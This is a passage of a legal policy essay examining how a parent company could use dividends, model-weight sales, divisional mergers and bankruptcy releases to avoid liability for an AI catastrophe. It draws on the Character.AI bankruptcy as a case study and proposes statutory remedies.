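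These laws can work on a large scale when the liability already exists. The oil company Kerr-McGee moved its valuable oil and gas business into a new company and left decades of pollution liabilities with its chemical business, Tronox, which it spun off in 2006. Tronox went bankrupt in 2009. A bankruptcy judge found that Kerr-McGee had acted to keep its best assets from being used to pay those liabilities, and Anadarko, which had bought the oil business, settled for $5.15 billion in 2014. But Kerr-McGee's polluted sites existed before the spin-off, whereas P can pay its dividend before any harm occurs. If the catastrophe comes five years later, the ordinary four-year period will already be over.

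### When a buyer takes on the seller's debts

S could instead sell its model. Suppose S has its usual $0.5 billion, including model weights worth $400 million, and sells the weights to T for $10 million. If the sale happens after the catastrophe, the victims should be able to undo it, because they are already creditors, S is insolvent and the price is far below the weights' value. But they would recover at most $390 million, less than 2% of their losses.

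They could also argue that T took on S's debts. A company that buys another's assets normally doesn't, with four traditional exceptions:

- the buyer agreed to take on the debts
- the sale was in effect a merger
- the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller
- the parties made the sale to escape the seller's debts

In California, a buyer can be a mere continuation of the seller if it paid too little to leave money for the seller's creditors and the two companies share officers, directors or shareholders. T paid $10 million and has the same owner as S, so the argument that T is a mere continuation of S is strong. If it succeeded, T would owe the full $20 billion, but it has less than $1 billion. The exception would help claimants much more if P had bought the weights itself, but P's lawyers would presumably avoid that.

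A rich, unrelated buyer that pays a fair price usually doesn't take on the seller's liability for the model. California has an additional exception, from *Ray v. Alad Corp.* (1977), in which a man fell from a defective ladder after its manufacturer had sold its business. The buyer went on making the same ladders under the same name. The California Supreme Court held the buyer liable, partly because the sale had left the injured man with nobody else to sue. New York's highest court declined to adopt this rule in 2006. To use the exception, victims would also have to persuade a court that an AI model is a product, which is unsettled.

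### The RAISE Act's transfer clauses

Under the New York State Senate's text of Print A of the 2025 RAISE bill, if a developer transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model and kept none for itself, the recipient became "the large developer" and was subject to the act's duties "after such transfer".

S could argue that this freed it from its obligations, because the words "the large developer" imply only one. The state could reply that the definition also covered anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, and selling the model does not change who trained it. S also remains responsible for earlier violations because of the words "after such transfer".

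The sale itself might have violated the bill, which prohibited deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined "deploy" to include making the model foreseeably available to third parties for use or copying, so S would have to argue that a sister company is not a third party.

S probably escaped later duties such as annual audits and reports of new incidents, but remained responsible for how it had trained, tested and sold the model. Ordinary tort claims also survived, because the bill preserved duties under other laws. The clause was still too generous to corporate groups. S had to give up its own rights, but its parent could keep a licence, so the group could change which company was responsible and still use the model.

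The 2026 act has the opposite gap. It defines a frontier developer only by training, so T does not become one by buying S's model. S remains a frontier developer, but it must report incidents only for "its" frontier models, and the sold model is no longer S's. T could therefore run the model without publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident.

The act requires large frontier developers to make a new ownership disclosure when a model changes hands, but T is not a large frontier developer. A penalty clause in the New York State Senate's text is broader and covers "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure. The act never defines "large frontier model," so T could argue that the penalty does not apply either.

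The ARCH Act's chain of development more clearly keeps the original trainer liable. S could still claim that it stopped being a developer when it gave up control of the model, so the bill should specify that developer status is determined as of when the developer did the work.

### The Texas two-step

A company that already faces enormous liabilities can try to separate them from its assets through a manoeuvre lawyers call the Texas two-step. Texas law lets a company divide itself into two companies and choose which one gets each asset and liability. The company with the liabilities then files for bankruptcy, which pauses lawsuits against it. Bankruptcy courts often extend the pause to the company with the assets.

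Johnson & Johnson used it against tens of thousands of people who said that talc in its baby powder had given them cancer. It made three attempts to settle the claims through the bankruptcy of a subsidiary:

| Filing | Subsidiary | Money behind it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | LTL Management | A funding agreement worth about $61.5 billion | An appeals court ordered dismissal in January 2023 |
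| April 2023 | LTL Management | A settlement offer of $8.9 billion over 25 years | A bankruptcy judge dismissed the case in July 2023 |
| September 2024 | Red River Talc | A settlement offer of about $8 billion over 25 years | A bankruptcy judge rejected the plan in March 2025 |

Johnson & Johnson's first attempt to resolve the claims through the bankruptcy of its subsidiary LTL failed because it had promised LTL so much money. The appeals court found that LTL was not in financial distress and so had no proper reason for bankruptcy. LTL replaced the funding agreement with a weaker one and filed again about two hours after the dismissal, but a judge found that it still was not in enough distress. In the third case, the judge objected to how lawyers had collected claimants' votes and to releases that some claimants had not agreed to. Johnson & Johnson then returned to fighting the claims in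 ordinary courts.

P would face a similar dilemma if it had trained the model itself and then, after the catastrophe, divided into two companies, leaving one with $20 billion in liability and only $0.5 billion in assets. If the other company promised to cover the damages, the indebted one might not be distressed enough for bankruptcy. Without that promise, the victims could challenge the division as a voidable transfer. Texas law treats a division as involving no transfer, but a court would be unlikely to let that wording defeat the claims of people the model had already injured. P is much better protected if it puts the project in S before training starts.

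The two-step can still delay claims. Johnson & Johnson's first two filings held up most talc trials for well over a year. Georgia-Pacific, a maker of building products, put its asbestos liabilities into a company called Bestwall, which filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina in 2017 and was still in bankruptcy in 2025. The federal appeals court there is more reluctant to dismiss such cases, so a parent facing AI claims would try to file there too.

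### Releases for parents after Purdue

Parent companies often offer money to a bankrupt subsidiary's victims in exchange for a release from all related claims. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a bankruptcy plan cannot release a party that is not itself bankrupt unless the claimants consent. The Sackler family had taken about $11 billion out of Purdue, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, in the years before it went bankrupt. The family offered up to $6 billion if the court would end opioid claims against it, including those of people who had not agreed.

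Justice Kavanaugh's dissent warned that victims could lose a settlement they needed, because a race to sue the family might leave most of them with nothing. The parties in Purdue later reached a larger settlement of about $7.4 billion, which releases the family only from the claims of those who agree. A judge approved it in November 2025. This one good result does not refute Kavanaugh's argument. But his concern matters little for P if a statute makes P liable, since P can pay $20 billion in full. It matters more if P owes nothing and would contribute only to end the lawsuits.

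The ruling also leaves P able to settle some claims without the victims' consent. A claim that S itself could bring, such as one to recover a dividend, belongs to S's bankruptcy estate (the pool of assets that pays its creditors), which can settle it with the judge's approval. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware extended this idea in *Emoral* (2014), ruling that people who blamed a chemical for their illnesses could not sue the company that had bought the manufacturer's assets. Their claim that the buyer was a continuation of the seller belonged to the manufacturer's estate, which had already released it.

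Courts often treat veil-piercing claims the same way. P might therefore pay S's estate $1 billion to settle those claims, and the victims could no longer bring them. If a statute made P liable for its own conduct, or gave each victim a separate claim against S's owner, the claims would be much harder to settle without the victims' consent.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy while injured people had claims against it, although the harm was far below the scale the ARCH Act covers. Families had sued over teenagers' suicides and self-harm before the company filed in Delaware in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million and reported that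 the company blamed high development costs.

The lawsuits had also deterred buyers. In a court declaration described in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026), a banker blamed "litigation and regulatory overhang" for the lack of interest. Kentucky and Pennsylvania, which had both sued the company, were on its list of the 20 largest unsecured creditors.

Most of Character.AI's value had left the company before its bankruptcy. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal in which it licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. Press reports at the time said that the deal bought out investors. *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (Siegler, 2026) contrasts that price with the $20 million Disney offered for some of the assets two years later.

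If the company passed some of Google's money to its shareholders, those payments were made about two months too early to fall within bankruptcy law's two-year period. The four-year period in state law could still cover them, but federal law protects many payments for shares unless creditors prove actual intent to hinder, delay or defraud them. The company also stayed in business for two more years, which makes it harder to prove that it was insolvent in 2024.

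By the time Character.ai filed for bankruptcy, Disney had also hired 66 of its 86 employees, and the company had $59.4 million in cash, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (2026). Disney expected to spend about $180 million over three years on roughly 65 of those employees, nine times the $20 million it offered for the company (Rijo, *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company*, 2026). The agreement specifies that this pay is not consideration for the company, so creditors have no claim on it. Voidable transfer law doesn't help creditors much, because a company doesn't own its employees.

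Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for Character.AI's app, brand and AI models in December with a bid of over $32 million. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) adds that Disney will pay $20 million for a licence and "certain Company claims". The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the winning bid at $24.7 million. Dent's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (2026) calls the buyer a "mystery company". The court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026.

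In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI asks the court to approve the sales "free and clear" of claims. In a 2003 case about the airline TWA, the appeals court that covers Delaware held that such a sale can prevent people from suing the buyer over the seller's conduct. If the judge approves the sales on these terms, families with existing claims will probably have to rely on the company's remaining cash and the sale proceeds, which they would share with other creditors. They could still sue the new owner for harm caused by its own conduct.

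Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai rewrites Disney sale notice after 39 states and DC object* that Disney's proposed order also included an injunction against claims by litigants and governments, and that the company would release its own claims against Disney and the staff Disney hired, going back to "the beginning of time". The states complained that the original notice did not warn creditors that they could lose claims against anyone other than the company. They wanted a plain-language notice sent to injury claimants and posted on the app.

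The company added a list of Disney's protections to the notice. The judge indicated on 30 October that he would overrule the objections to the bidding rules, and he approved them on 4 November, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). Most objections to the sale were due on 18 November, almost two weeks before the auction, so families had to object before they knew who would own the app.

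Notice matters most for people who do not yet know they have a claim. General Motors sold its main business free and clear in 2009 without telling drivers about a defective ignition switch. In 2016 a federal appeals court let many of them sue the new company because they had no fair chance to object to the sale. A family that learns years after a developer's bankruptcy sale what a chatbot told its child might make a similar argument.

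Google is better able to pay damages than the bankrupt company. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died in 2024, sued Google and Character Technologies, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims against both proceed. Both companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. The Kentucky Attorney General's lawsuit, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc*, also names the founders as defendants.

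Bankruptcy automatically pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company only, so other families can normally continue suing Google and the founders. After *Purdue*, a bankruptcy plan cannot end claims over Google's own conduct without the families' consent. But a claim that Google is liable because it took over the company's business might belong to the bankruptcy estate rather than the families, as in *Emoral*.

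### Keeping money and responsibility in place

A liability statute could combine the two versions of the RAISE Act by making anyone who acquires a frontier model's weights liable for harm the model causes from then on, while keeping the original developer liable too. The statute should base the buyer's liability on the buyer's own use or release of the model, because a bankruptcy sale can free a buyer from the seller's debts but not from liability for its own later conduct.

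Permanent liability would make it harder for founders to sell a small laboratory, even to a careful and wealthy buyer. The law could release the original developer from liability for later harm once a regulator confirms that the buyer has enough capital or insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already reviews a buyer's finances before it lets an operator transfer a reactor licence. T would fail such a review, so S could not escape liability by selling to it.

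Developers should have to notify the regulator before a transfer, perhaps 60 days before selling or exclusively licensing their weights, dividing the company, or paying out more than a tenth of its assets. They should also have to give notice of a deal in which another company licenses the technology and hires most of the technical staff, since Google's and Disney's deals with Character.AI moved much of that company's value without a takeover. The regulator should be able to block a transaction that leaves the developer too little to compensate victims, but not to stop employees from changing jobs.

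Ordinary corporate law does little to limit dividends. Delaware, for example, lets a company pay them out of its surplus, which is roughly its assets minus its debts and the nominal value of its shares. Insurance law is stricter. An insurer generally has to tell its state regulator before paying an unusually large dividend to its parent, and the regulator has 30 days to object.

If S had to keep $20 billion while the model was in use, it could pay P only $10 billion of its $30 billion. That would tie up a lot of money, so a legislature might prefer to let victims recover past dividends from a controlling parent. With a ten-year recovery period, P could take the $29.5 billion but would have to return $19.5 billion after the catastrophe, whether or not S had been insolvent. The $50 million precaution would then save the group $100 million a year in expected losses, compared with $2.5 million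 if P could keep the dividend. Small shareholders should be exempt because they don't control dividends or know much about the model.

The statute should also treat victims of a later catastrophe as creditors from the day training began and start the time limit for voidable transfer claims when the harm occurs. If a developer splits into two companies, each should be liable for the full damages.

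State legislatures cannot change federal bankruptcy law, so a judge might still sell S's model free of some of these claims or make victims share S's assets with its lenders. But an insurer or parent company that has promised to pay victims directly generally still owes them when S goes bankrupt.
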